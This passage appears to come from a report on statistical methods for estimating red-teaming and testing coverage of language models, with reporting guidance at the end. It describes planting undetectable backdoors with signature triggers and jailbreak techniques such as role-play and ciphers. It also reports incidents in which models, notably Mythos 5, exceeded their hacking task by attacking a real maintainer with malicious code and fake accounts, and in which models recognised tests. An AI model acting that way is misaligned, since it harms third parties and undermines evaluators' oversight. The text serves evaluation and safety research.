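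Doubling the length of the runs changed some estimates for the rarest texts by nearly their own size, so Dorman and colleagues trust only the order of magnitude of those estimates. The method also assumes that the runs reached every important kind of rare text. Dorman and colleagues discarded stages in which separate runs disagreed, but that check can't reveal a kind of text that every run missed.

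Readability suits this method because every text has a readability score, so the sampler can move gradually towards harder text. Many safety properties are either satisfied or violated, so the tester needs a substitute score that starts to rise before a violation appears. Building a good one may be the hardest part. Computation is less of an obstacle, since the experiments took about a billion tokens, about as many as Google's models processed every few seconds in 2025.

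Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) avoid biased sampling in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. Their method writes many responses in parallel and pauses at intervals to group the unfinished ones by how likely they seem to end in a violation. It copies responses in sparsely filled groups and drops some from crowded ones, adjusting the weights so that each group's total weight stays the same. For example, ten copies of a response with a weight of 1% would each have a weight of 0.1%. The estimate is the total weight of the responses that end in a violation. Liu and colleagues prove that its average over repeated runs equals the true probability even if the grouping is poor, although any single run may find no violations.

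Both methods work on one prompt at a time. Dorman and colleagues suggest combining theirs with the forecasts of Jones and colleagues to cover many prompts, but the result would then also depend on the straight line used in those forecasts.

### Triggers that no sample contains

Someone with access to a model's training can plant a *backdoor*, a hidden fault that makes the model misbehave only when the input contains a particular trigger. Suppose the trigger is a string of ten tokens chosen at random from a vocabulary of 100,000. There are 10⁵⁰ such strings, so a billion random ten-token prompts would have about a 1 in 10⁴¹ chance of including the trigger. The rule of three would then correctly bound the harm rate at three in a billion, because the rate under the test distribution is close to zero. But whoever planted the backdoor knows the trigger and can make the model fail every time.

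Forecasting from near misses doesn't help if the model behaves normally on prompts without the trigger, because the scores for those prompts then contain no sign of the fault. Rare-event sampling doesn't help either, because it explores the responses to a prompt that lacks the trigger.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that even a clever search can fail. In its construction, an attacker alters a model to check whether one part of its input is a valid *digital signature* for the rest. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check with a public key. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer the attacker wants, and otherwise it gives its normal answer. To find an input on which the altered model differs from the original, a tester would have to forge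 a signature, which no practical computation can do under standard cryptographic assumptions.

The theorem is about classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. The signature construction hides the backdoor only from testers who can't look inside the model, because someone who could might notice the signature check. For some simpler learning methods, Goldwasser and colleagues built backdoors that are undetectable even to a tester who has all the model's weights and training data.

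## Estimating how much of a space has been searched

When a model checker runs out of memory, its visited set shows how many states it has found but not how many it has missed, so engineers have to estimate the total to calculate its coverage. Tromp estimated the total for chess by sampling from a candidate set, but most programs have no practical test for whether a candidate state is reachable, so the estimate has to come from the search itself.

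### Sampling the edge of the search

One method comes from Taleghani and Atlee's *State-Space Coverage Estimation* (2009):

1. Search breadth-first until the search has used a set share of the available memory (60% in the main tests). The queue then holds many states with transitions that the search hasn't tried.
2. Pick an untried transition at random. If it leads to a new state, explore everything reachable from there and count the new states. Otherwise, pick another.
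3. Repeat until memory runs out, then work out the average number of new states per sampled transition, ignoring transitions that led to a visited state.
4. Count the untried transitions that still lead to unvisited states, and multiply by that average. The result is the estimated number of unvisited states.

In their example, the breadth-first phase visits four states and leaves six untried transitions. Sampling two of these uncovers six new states, or three per transition. Of the other four transitions, two lead to unvisited states, so the method estimates that 2 × 3 = 6 states remain. The search has visited ten states, so its estimated coverage is 10/16, or 63%. Only three states actually remain, so the true coverage is 10/13, or 77%.

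Taleghani and Atlee tested the method on nine Java programs, which ranged from about 60,000 to 1.45 million states. They already knew how many states each program had, so they could stop a search at a chosen coverage and compare the estimate with the actual coverage. They did this ten times for each program and stopping point.

| True coverage | Average error (percentage points) | Worst error (percentage points) |
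|---|---|---|
| 3% | 5 | 25 |
| 10% | 5 | 11 |
| 25% | 6 | 18 |
| 50% | 9 | 24 |
| 75% | 10 | 31 |
| 95% | 8 | 37 |

The estimates showed no clear tendency to be too high or too low. An error of 5 percentage points is small when a search has covered 50% of the space, but large when it has covered 3%. In the worst run at 3%, the estimate was 28%, which implies a state space about a ninth of its real size. Ikeda, Jibiki and Kuno (2013) also note, in *Coverage Estimation in Model Checking with Bitstate Hashing*, that existing estimates are not very accurate when a search has covered only a small part of the space. Any search of a language model with an open text box covers far less than 3%.

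### Bottlenecks

The method assumes that sampled transitions lead to about as many states as unsampled ones. This assumption fails when there is a *bottleneck*, a state with few ways in that leads to many others.

Suppose a search has visited 1,000 states and has 100 untried transitions. Ninety-nine of them lead to 10 new states each, and the last leads to a million. If the search samples ten transitions, it has a 90% chance of missing the last one, in which case it estimates that 900 states remain and that its coverage is 55%, when the true coverage is 0.1%. If the sample includes the last transition, and memory is large enough to explore all million states, the average rises to about 100,000 states per transition. The search then estimates that 9 million states remain and that its coverage is 10%, when the true coverage is 99.9%.

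Taleghani and Atlee expect their estimates to be less accurate for programs with many bottlenecks. A longer breadth-first phase helps if it gets past the bottlenecks before sampling starts.

Taleghani and Atlee tracked how often a search reached new states and found that a falling rate didn't show that the search was nearly complete. They tested this on the dining philosophers, a standard exercise in which several processes compete for shared resources. The share of transitions that led to a new state fell steeply at first, then declined slowly, and was still moderate when the search had visited every state. The other programs they examined behaved similarly, and they found no way to use the rate to improve the estimates.

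### The overlap between two searches

*Capture–recapture* needs no transitions at all. Ecologists use it to count fish in a lake by catching and marking some, releasing them, and seeing how many of a second catch have marks. If two searches find n₁ and n₂ items, with m in common, the estimated total is

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m.

Suppose one red team finds 12 types of failure in a model and another finds 10, with 6 in common. The second team found half of the types the first team found. If it also found half of all the types that exist, there are 20 in total, and the teams have missed four because they found 16 between them. For small numbers, statisticians prefer Chapman's version of this estimate, (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1, where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers each team found and m is the number in common. It gives 19.4 here.

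Software engineers have used the idea since 1992 to estimate how many defects remain after several people have inspected a design. Pelánek and Šimeček tried it on state spaces, using the overlap between two random searches, and also tried a second technique. Taleghani and Atlee report that these earlier estimates put coverage in the correct one of three broad bands 42% to 72% of the time. Their own method did so 78% to 93% of the time, though on different programs.

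The formula assumes that finding an item in one search makes it no more or less likely to turn up in the other. This can fail even when two teams never communicate, because some failures are easier to find than others. Suppose each team has a 90% chance of finding each of a model's 20 easy failure types and a 10% chance of finding each of its 80 hard ones. On average, each team finds 26 types, with 17 in common, so the estimated total is 40 instead of 100. Together the teams would have found 35 types, which they would think was 88% of the total instead of 35%.

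Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, used incomplete logs to estimate how many actions AI agents had taken. Two of the logs passed through relays that failed at the same time, so they tended to lose the same actions. A 95% interval calculated from those two logs contained the true count in only 10 of 277 runs. The intervals were typically about four actions wide, and their narrowness gave no sign that the estimates were on average 54 too low, out of roughly 330 actions.

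Theodoro then added a different kind of evidence, the changes the agents had left behind in the files and databases they worked on. The interval now contained the true count in 269 of the 277 runs. (Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs because of technical faults.)

Mistaken findings have the opposite effect and make the estimate too high. Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026), in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*, searched the text of a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis for places where one file uses a definition from another. About 18% of the matches were false. Combining all the matches with a complete index of the real uses gave an estimate 1.22 times the true total, because a false match adds to one list and can never appear in the other. A red team whose oracle raises false alarms would overestimate the number of missing failures for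 the same reason. Two teams that divided the topics between them would also overestimate it, because their findings would overlap little however thoroughly they worked.

### Kinds seen only once

The *Good–Turing estimator* needs only one search. It estimates the probability that the next draw will be of a kind not yet seen as

f₁ / n,

where n is the number of draws so far and f₁ is the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once, known as *singletons*. I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. Suppose a tester collects 200 harmful responses and sorts them into types, and eight types appear only once. The probability that the next harmful response will be of a new type is then about 8/200, or 4%.

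The estimate works because a draw removed from the sample would be new to the remaining draws only if its type appears nowhere else, which is true of f₁ of the n draws. It gives the total probability of the undiscovered types, not how many there are, so the 4% could belong to one type or to a thousand very rare ones.

Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied the estimator to *fuzzing*, which tests software by feeding it huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. A fuzzer called AFL ran for 12 hours on a library that reads JPEG images and tried 63.6 million inputs. These took 4,944 different paths through the code, 447 of them only once. The estimated probability that the next input would take a new path was therefore 447/63.6 million, or about 7 in a million. No input had crashed the library, and Böhme counts a crash as a new path, so the same figure is also an estimated upper limit on the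 probability that the next input would crash it.

Böhme estimated the number of undiscovered paths with Chao1, a formula from ecology: f₁²/(2f₂), where f₁ and f₂ are the numbers of paths seen exactly once and exactly twice. After 12 hours, 70 paths had been seen exactly twice, which gave an estimate of about 1,430 missing paths and 78% coverage. After a week, AFL had found 5,392 paths, and the estimated total was 5,408. Based on that later total, coverage at 12 hours was about 91%.

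AFL builds new inputs from earlier ones that reached new code, so it doesn't sample from a fixed distribution. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) point out in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that the probability of finding a particular error rises during such a search, whereas the standard estimators assume that it stays the same. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, report that estimates of the total in earlier evaluations tended to be too low, and they propose experiments to test whether coverage feedback is the reason. The same problem arises when a human red-teamer learns from each reply.

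The estimator also works only if repeats are recorded. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability*, propose using f₁/n to decide when software is ready for release, counting each user's encounter with a bug as one draw. They warn that public bug archives are unsuitable because people usually report a bug only once, however many users it affects. If a list has exactly one entry per bug, every bug is a singleton and the estimate is 100%.

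Near-duplicates cause the opposite error. *Next-token functional estimation* (2026) describes a process that draws an item from a very large set and always repeats it at least once before drawing another. If each item appears two or three times in a row, the next draw is new about 40% of the time. But at most two items, the first and the last, can appear only once in the sample, so the estimated chance of a new item is close to zero. A red team that retries every successful prompt with slightly different wording would produce a similar record.

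Even with good data, f₁/n is an upper bound only on average. In one of Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas's simulations, 25 users each encountered one of 20 equally common bugs. The estimate was below the true probability of a new bug in 47% of samples.

A single trial may also reveal several kinds at once. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give the example of a program whose hundredth test run is the first to enter a long, rarely used branch. The number of code elements seen only once (singletons) jumps from 4 to 1,021, and f₁/n gives an impossible probability of 10.21. They instead count the runs that contain at least one singleton. Three of the hundred runs do, so the estimate is 3%. On eight real programs, this method cut the typical error to a fifth of its previous size. Red teams could count responses in the same way, since one long answer may contain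 several types of failure.

### Uses on language models

Researchers have begun to apply these estimators to language models, mostly for questions other than safety. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) uses a refined version of Good–Turing to estimate how many things, such as theorems, a model knows but has not yet produced. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses facts that occur once in a model's training data to estimate how often a question will be about a fact missing from that data.

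Theodoro cites two recent uses of capture–recapture. One estimates how complete a language model's security audit is, treating each way of examining the software as a separate search. The other estimates how many labelling errors a group of language-model judges has missed. The intervals in the second case were valid but too wide to be more useful than counting the errors found.

### Undiscovered types of failure

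To use either estimator, a red team has to decide which failures are of the same type. A model checker can test whether two states are identical, but no equivalent test exists for two harmful answers. If the team treats every wording as its own type, 200 harmful responses might give 200 singletons and a Good–Turing estimate of 100%. If it sorts them into three broad topics, there may be no singletons, which would make the estimate zero. The team therefore has to fix the categories before it sees the results, and the estimate applies only to those categories.

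Two teams that know the same techniques will also tend to find the same failures. Suppose a model has 300 types of failure. Role-play can trigger 40 of them, and the other 260 appear only when the user writes the request in a cipher. Both teams use only role-play and find 20 types each, with 10 in common. The formula gives a total of 40, so the teams conclude that they have found 75% of the failures (30 of 40), when they have found 10% (30 of 300). Their estimate is correct only for failures that role-play can trigger, just as Böhme's figures hold only for inputs that AFL could generate.

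More role-play wouldn't correct the mistake. Eventually every type that role-play can trigger would have appeared several times, and the Good–Turing estimate would fall to zero. The first team to try a cipher would then find new types almost immediately. A new technique acts like the bottleneck in the earlier example, where a single transition led to a million states. The red team is in a worse position than the model checker, though, because the transition into the bottleneck is in the model checker's queue, where random sampling may pick it, while a red team can't sample a technique that nobody has thought of.

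Using different methods makes a shared blind spot less likely, as the different kind of evidence did in Theodoro's test. But the methods must still be able to find some of the same failures. If one team uses only role-play and the other only ciphers, their findings in this example don't overlap, and the basic formula divides by zero.

*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) limits the Good–Turing estimate to attackers whose resources and tools are no better than the tester's. For a language model, this excludes anyone who invents a new jailbreak. The related Good–Toulmin estimator predicts how many new kinds further draws will reveal, but *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (2026) notes that it can become unstable once the further draws outnumber the original sample. A red team with 10,000 trials could use it to predict how many new kinds of failure another 10,000 would reveal, but not how many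 would appear in a billion queries a day.

Fixing a failure can also make the estimate out of date. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas compare a bug to a closed door, because users can't reach any bugs behind it until someone fixes it. If half of all users crash at the sign-in screen, testers will see that bug many times, so it will add nothing to f₁. Once developers fix it, those users can run into bugs that no tester could have reached. Retraining a language model to refuse one kind of attack may change its responses to many other prompts, so the red team would need a new sample from the retrained model.

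## What red-teaming reports count as coverage

A red team rarely knows how many failures it has missed, so it usually reports something easier to count, such as the risk areas or languages it tried. Each count is out of some total, but that total is never the set of inputs the model can receive.

| Denominator | What full coverage means | What can still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Harm categories | Testers tried, or broke, every category on a list | Other requests in the same category |
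| Policy rules | The same, for every rule in a usage policy | Harms that the policy doesn't mention |
| Attack techniques | Testers used every technique they know | Techniques nobody has thought of |
| Languages | Testers used every supported language | Slang, dialects and mixed languages |
| Combinations of prompt features | Every combination of the listed features occurred | Features that aren't on the list |
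| Clusters of embeddings | Every cluster of similar prompts has a member in the test | Differences within a cluster |
| Neurons | Every neuron was active at least once | Combinations of active neurons |

Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, use six threat categories, such as data theft and misuse of tools. A detector scores each response in each category, and

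coverage = (categories in which at least one response scores above the threshold) / 6.

Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak-Zero*, pair the 14 policy rules of Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, with eight languages, which makes 112 pairs. For each pair, an attacking model writes 10,000 prompts. If x is the number that succeed and aren't near-copies of one another, then

coverage = (pairs with x > 1,000) / 112.

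Both formulas count the failures testers found, so a model that never misbehaved would score 0% however thoroughly anyone tested it. Hu and colleagues note that a high score can mean either a good red team or an unsafe model. A developer who writes "we covered all 14 policies" probably means that testers tried prompts under each one, which neither formula measures. A low score can also mislead, because a model could fail on exactly 1,000 distinct prompts in every pair, 112,000 in all, and still have 0% coverage.

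Hu and colleagues also measure diversity. They turn up to 1,000 successful prompts per pair into *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and group similar ones into clusters. They then average the number of clusters over the 112 pairs. This average can't be expressed as a share of all topics, because nobody knows how many topics there are to find.

The number of possible combinations grows quickly as features are added. Twelve risk areas, 10 attack techniques, 8 languages and 5 conversation lengths make 4,800 combinations. Twelve prompts can include every area, technique, language and length at least once, but they cover only 0.25% of the combinations. Covering every pair of features takes at least 120 prompts and can still miss a failure that needs three features at once.

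Neuron coverage is mostly of historical interest. Software testers often measure the share of a program's lines that their tests run, but a neural network runs nearly the same lines on every input. *DeepXplore* (2017), by Pei, Cao and colleagues, proposed instead counting the neurons whose output passes a threshold on at least one test input. In 2020, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues found that increasing neuron coverage produced test sets that caught fewer defects and contained inputs that were less natural. The crossroads example shows one reason to distrust the measure. A tester who has watched each light go through a full cycle while the other stayed red has seen every colour on both lights. With the bad wiring, that tester has still missed four reachable states, including the one in which both lights are green.

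### Categories as unproven abstractions

Suppose a red team tries 20 prompts in every harm category and sees no violation. These prompts cover the categories only if the model would treat every other prompt in them the same way. The categories would then be a sound abstraction, like the groups of states in model checking. But a model checker makes its groups sound by counting a group as bad if any state in it is bad, while the red team counts a category as clean because the few prompts it tried were clean.

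*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) directly tests whether wording matters. Gaikwad gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 75 harmful requests from HarmBench, in English and in machine translations into five other languages. Some of the requests came with a passage of supporting text. A small classifier judged the replies.

| Language | Unsafe replies to plain requests (of 50) | Unsafe replies to requests with supporting text (of 25) |
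|---|---|---|
| English | 0 | 0 |
| Hindi | 2 | 5 |
| Swahili | 2 | 6 |
| Bengali | 4 | 4 |
| Yoruba | 1 | 6 |
| Tagalog | 2 | 3 |

With no unsafe replies in English, the upper bound on the harm rate there is 3.9%, while the rate across the other languages was 9.3% (35 of 375). Gaikwad calculates that a gap this large would occur by chance about once in 770 tries. That slightly overstates the evidence, because the 375 prompts are the same 75 requests in five languages. But even in Tagalog, which had the fewest unsafe replies, the five requests whose verdicts differed from English were all safe in English and unsafe in Tagalog, which would happen by chance one time in 32.

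The cause is less clear, since translation errors, classifier mistakes and thin training data in these languages could all contribute. No Yoruba speaker checked the six replies counted in Yoruba's 24%. Gaikwad also tested 25 requests for copyrighted text but left them out because the model's failure to comply in Yoruba showed a lack of ability rather than better behaviour. The model could recite English song lyrics but couldn't write fluent Yoruba ones.

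Wording also matters within one language. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in April 2026 that a user's phrasing affects how sycophantic a model is, meaning how readily it tells users what they want to hear.

An even larger difference appeared in a study of an incident at AISI in July 2026. The institute had given several models a hacking challenge with access to the real internet. Mythos 5, a model from Anthropic, submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation with simulated tools. During a long task, a model receives a summary of earlier work. The researchers added to this summary up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the challenge.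 They then either let Mythos 5 continue the task or asked it about the maintainer.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person, but with all 16 additions it continued the attack in every sample. When the summary also contained a section telling the model not to attack, the model still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. A red team that tested "attacks on outsiders" by asking questions would have recorded good answers, even though the model carried out the attack when given the task.

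Most of the other models also attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would cause harm. But this finding depended on the wording of the question, and only three of the seven models showed a clear gap between answers and actions when the question was simply whether the maintainer was real.

Some categories also mix clearly harmful prompts with borderline and harmless ones. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined ten prompts from a published benchmark's "Political Activities" category. They judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one prompt, and that seven were borderline and two were harmless. A high rate of compliance in that category is therefore weak evidence about a model's safety.

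Categories are still useful for planning. If the log contains no prompts about election fraud, nobody has tested election fraud, and we can conclude this without assuming anything about how the model generalises. Wei and colleagues require category coverage in their search so that it can't use its whole budget on variants of one success. A violation is also real whether or not the model responds the same way to every prompt in the category.

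When prompts in one category get different verdicts, testers can split the category, much as abstraction refinement splits a group after a false alarm. Gaikwad's results suggest splitting by language and trying more requests with supporting text. Splitting produces smaller categories, but the red team has still only sampled each one, so the process can't end in a proof as refinement can.

### Harms missing from the list

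Testers can also search every category on their list when the list itself is missing categories. Gaikwad calls this the *threat-model coverage gap*, the distance between the population a test's designers had in mind and the population that uses the system. An automated attacker can search a fixed list faster and more cheaply than people can, but it doesn't add the missing categories.

The note draws on two older cases. In 1993 the security researcher Ross Anderson surveyed fraud at cash machines and traced almost all of it to faulty installation and human procedure. Cryptographers had concentrated on the mathematics, which rarely failed. In the other case, manufacturers calibrated pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen, mostly on people with light skin. A 2020 study found that Black patients were nearly three times as likely as white patients to have dangerously low oxygen that the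 device read as normal.

One objection is that developers learn after release about harms that testing missed, and fix them. Gaikwad accepts that this helps, and points out that a 2023 study got past GPT-4's safeguards with 79% of its translated requests, compared with 9.3% in the new test. (The two tests used different models and methods, so the difference doesn't measure progress.) But incident databases rely mainly on English-language news, so a harm in Yoruba may never reach the people who could fix it.

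Gaikwad's experiment supports only part of the argument. It used a translation of HarmBench's existing list, so it found known harms in neglected languages but didn't show that any harms were missing from the list. The practical advice is sound either way. A report should give separate figures for how efficiently testers searched the list and how fast they added new categories to it. It should also state which languages, jurisdictions and uses it left out.

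### Comparing attack success rates

Many reports summarise red-teaming results with an *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests for which an attack worked, and use it to rank models or attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for such comparisons. The rates must estimate quantities that are worth comparing (*conceptual coherence*), and the estimates must be accurate (*measurement validity*).

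Chouldechova and colleagues define what an attack success rate measures through a threat model with three parts: the criteria for success, a probability distribution over harmful requests, and the conditions of the attack, such as what the attacker knows and can use. The rate also depends on how the results for each request are combined. One published comparison reported success rates of 89% for a new attack and 31% for an older one, but the new attack had 392 responses to choose from for each request, while the older one had a single response. A request with a 1% chance of success on each try would succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time, so the two rates measure different things. Repetition alone can raise the rate substantially. When Chouldechova and colleagues put 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each at temperature 2, 83% of the requests succeeded at least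 once. An earlier study had reported 31% for the same requests with one response each, though it used a different judge.

The judge can spoil a comparison even when the testers count in the same way. Suppose the true success rate is α, and the judge flags a share TPR of real violations and a share FPR of harmless responses. The measured rate will then average

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

In one example, two models each have a true violation rate of 50%, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's responses correctly. Yet the measured rates are 46% for the first model and 60% for the second. This happens if the judge catches 76% of the first model's violations and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless responses, but catches 90% of the second model's violations and wrongly flags 30% of its harmless responses. Reports therefore need to give the judge's error rates for each model separately.

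### Models that recognise a test

A model's input includes clues about whether it is being tested, such as oddly named machines or tool results that look invented. If those clues affect the model's behaviour, looking like a test is a feature of the input, as its language is. An evaluation in which every prompt looks like a test doesn't cover prompts that don't, just as an English-only evaluation doesn't cover Welsh.

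Järviniemi and colleagues encountered this problem when they tested eight models on 100 simulated hacking challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge in 60% of samples, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four did so in 1% or less. They included Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released after Mythos 5.

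The newer Anthropic models attacked less, but they were also much more likely to suspect that they were in a test of alignment, meaning whether a model keeps to its intended goals and limits. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of samples. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the fall in attacks comes from better alignment and how much from better recognition of tests. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack either, but the reasons it gave for stopping were mostly practical obstacles, so its attack rate may rise if attacks become easier.

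Recognising a simulation can also raise the measured rate, because a model that believes its targets are simulated may attack when it would not attack real people. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of samples that its tool results were fabricated, so its measured rate of 32% might be higher than its rate on the real internet. Its attacks still went beyond the task it had been given. AISI's researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation, partly because Mythos 5 wrongly described real people as simulated during the incident.

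A report can at least separate runs in which the model mentions a possible test from runs in which it doesn't. Suppose a model commits no violations in 300 runs but mentions a possible test in 250 of them. The upper bound on its violation rate is 1% across all 300 runs, but 5.8% across the 50 in which it mentioned no test. Even 5.8% may be too low, since a model can notice a test without mentioning it. More varied tests may not help much. Kaur argues that if a model adopts one strategy whenever it infers a test, each further test mainly provides evidence about that strategy.

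### What developers and institutes write

When Anthropic launched Mythos 5, it wrote that the model's level of misaligned behaviour in an automated assessment "was low, and similar to that of Opus 4.8". This result covered only the assessment's own scenarios, which are described in the system card (the safety document that accompanies a model). The similarity didn't extend to the kind of task in AISI's later simulations, where Mythos 5 attacked more than seven times as often as Opus 4.8, though part of that gap may be because Opus 4.8 often ran out of context before finishing.

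In the same system card, Anthropic summarises the red-teaming of the model's cybersecurity safeguards and concludes that breaking them "is extremely difficult (though not impossible)". The sentence gives no number of attackers, hours or independent attempts, or success rate for the same attackers against safeguards with a known weakness.

OpenAI's announcement of *GPT-6 Astra* described a new test of whether a model facing a hard or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra "in 0% of cases". The sentence reporting this result doesn't give the number of cases. At 95% confidence, zero out of 50 would be consistent with a true rate of up to 5.8%, and zero out of 1,000 with up to 0.3%. In AISI's simulations the order was reversed, with 7% for Sol and 32% for Astra. Both results can be correct, because the tests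 used different scenarios and different definitions of failure, but neither shows how often Astra exceeds its limits in general.

AISI's *Incident Report* gives the total number of runs as well as the number with incidents. The institute ran one challenge 122 times across several models, and in 10 of those runs agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Pooling the results obscures a large difference between models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), nine of those 10 runs came from Mythos 5, which was run 43 times, a rate of 21%. If both organisations counted in the same way, the other models together had one such run in 79.

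Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports the largest denominator, about 481 million transcripts. It examines four earlier cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts had found three of them but missed the fourth because the search for transcripts with possible internet access had overlooked some. Anthropic then widened the search to the 481 million, used an initial filter to select 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and had Claude review those. This scan found the four known incidents again and "no other cases of similar or worse severity".

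Finding the four known cases again is a useful but weak check on the method. A scan that caught only 47% of such incidents would still have a 5% chance of catching all four. The check is weaker still if the designers had those cases in mind when they built the filter. The claim therefore covers only what this filter and reviewer found in 481 million transcripts, and the figure alone doesn't show how many incidents they would miss.

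Kaur reviewed nine public documents from AI developers and found only one result that gave exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials. None of the documents reported how strongly results from related prompts were correlated.

### An audit of one sentence

Consider an invented sentence from a system card: "We comprehensively tested the model across 12 risk areas with 50,000 prompts." It doesn't give a result. "Comprehensively" has no denominator, and "across 12 risk areas" would be true if 11 areas had one prompt each and the twelfth had 49,989. Suppose the developer's records fill in the rest:

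- Specialists wrote a large pool of harmful requests for each area. Testers drew 1,000 at random, from 20 on biological weapons to 200 on fraud.
- A language model reworded each request in 50 ways, which made 50,000 prompts. All were single messages in English, and the model under test had no tools.
- A judge model flagged 30 responses, all about fraud, which came from four of the 200 fraud requests. Staff confirmed all 30. In a separate check, the judge had caught 90% of known violations.

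Kaur proposes a reporting template with 22 fields, which a developer would complete separately for each harm category. The most important ones for biological weapons would look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Threat model | A novice who types one message in English |
| Procedure | Fixed prompts that don't adapt to replies |
| Trial unit | One prompt |
| Trials | 1,000 (20 requests, 50 wordings each) |
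| Violations | 0 |
| Responses per prompt | 1 |
| Correlation between wordings of one request (ρ) | Unknown |
| 95% upper bound if prompts are independent | 0.3% |
| Bound adjusted for related prompts | 0.9% if ρ is 0.1; 3.3% if ρ is 0.5; 14% if ρ is 1 |
| Success rate on a model known to have the fault | Not measured |
| Success rate on an acceptably safe model | Not measured |
| Distance from real prompts | Not measured |
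| Success with attack types kept out of development | Not measured |

The adjusted bounds come from a beta-binomial model, which lets the harm rate vary from request to request and is one of the methods Kaur recommends for related prompts. The testers can't estimate ρ from this run because the results are all the same, which leaves no variation to measure. If ρ is 1, every rewording gets the same verdict as the original, and the 1,000 prompts provide only as much information as 20 independent ones.

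Kaur's template also includes the question of how strong the evidence needs to be. Suppose releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the developer initially thinks both equally likely. To justify release, the clean result then has to shift the odds towards safety by a factor of 100. If "unsafe" means a harm rate of 1% and "safe" means half that, 915 independent clean prompts are enough. If "unsafe" means 0.1%, the developer needs 9,204, far more than this test included.

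The template has no separate field for the judge's mistakes. Since this judge misses one violation in ten, the developer should divide each bound by 0.9, which raises the 0.9% to about 1%. With that correction, the records support these claims:

- "We tested 1,000 requests in 12 risk areas, each in 50 wordings. The number of requests per area ranged from 20 to 200."
- "On biological weapons, our judge flagged none of 1,000 responses. For requests drawn from the same pool and reworded in the same way, the harm rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence if ρ is 0.1, and below about 15% if extra wordings add no information."
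- "The model can help with fraud. It did so in 30 of 10,000 responses, which came from four of 200 requests."
- "We didn't test other languages, longer conversations or the use of tools, and we didn't check whether the model recognised the test."

These claims are longer and less impressive than the original sentence, but a reader can check each one against the records. Other kinds of evidence permit different wording:

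| Evidence | Strongest permissible wording |
|---|---|
| A model checker visited every reachable state | "No reachable state of the system we described violates this property." |
| Testers ran every prompt a form can produce, with one fixed response to each | "With this software and hardware, our judge found no violation in any response the form can produce." |
| A tool bounded the responses to one prompt | "For this prompt, these settings and this length limit, the probability of a violation is between a and b." |
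| A random sample of prompts was clean | "For prompts drawn this way, the harm rate is below x with 95% confidence." |
| A hand-picked set of prompts was clean | "Our judge found no violation in one response to each of these n prompts." |
| Independent campaigns by skilled attackers failed | "None of n campaigns succeeded. The same method broke a model with a known fault in x of y attempts." |
| Testers tried every category | "We tried at least n prompts in each category on this list." |
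| The model often suspected a test | "We saw no violations, but the model mentioned a possible test in x% of runs." |
| Testers reproduced a violation | "The model can do this under these conditions." |
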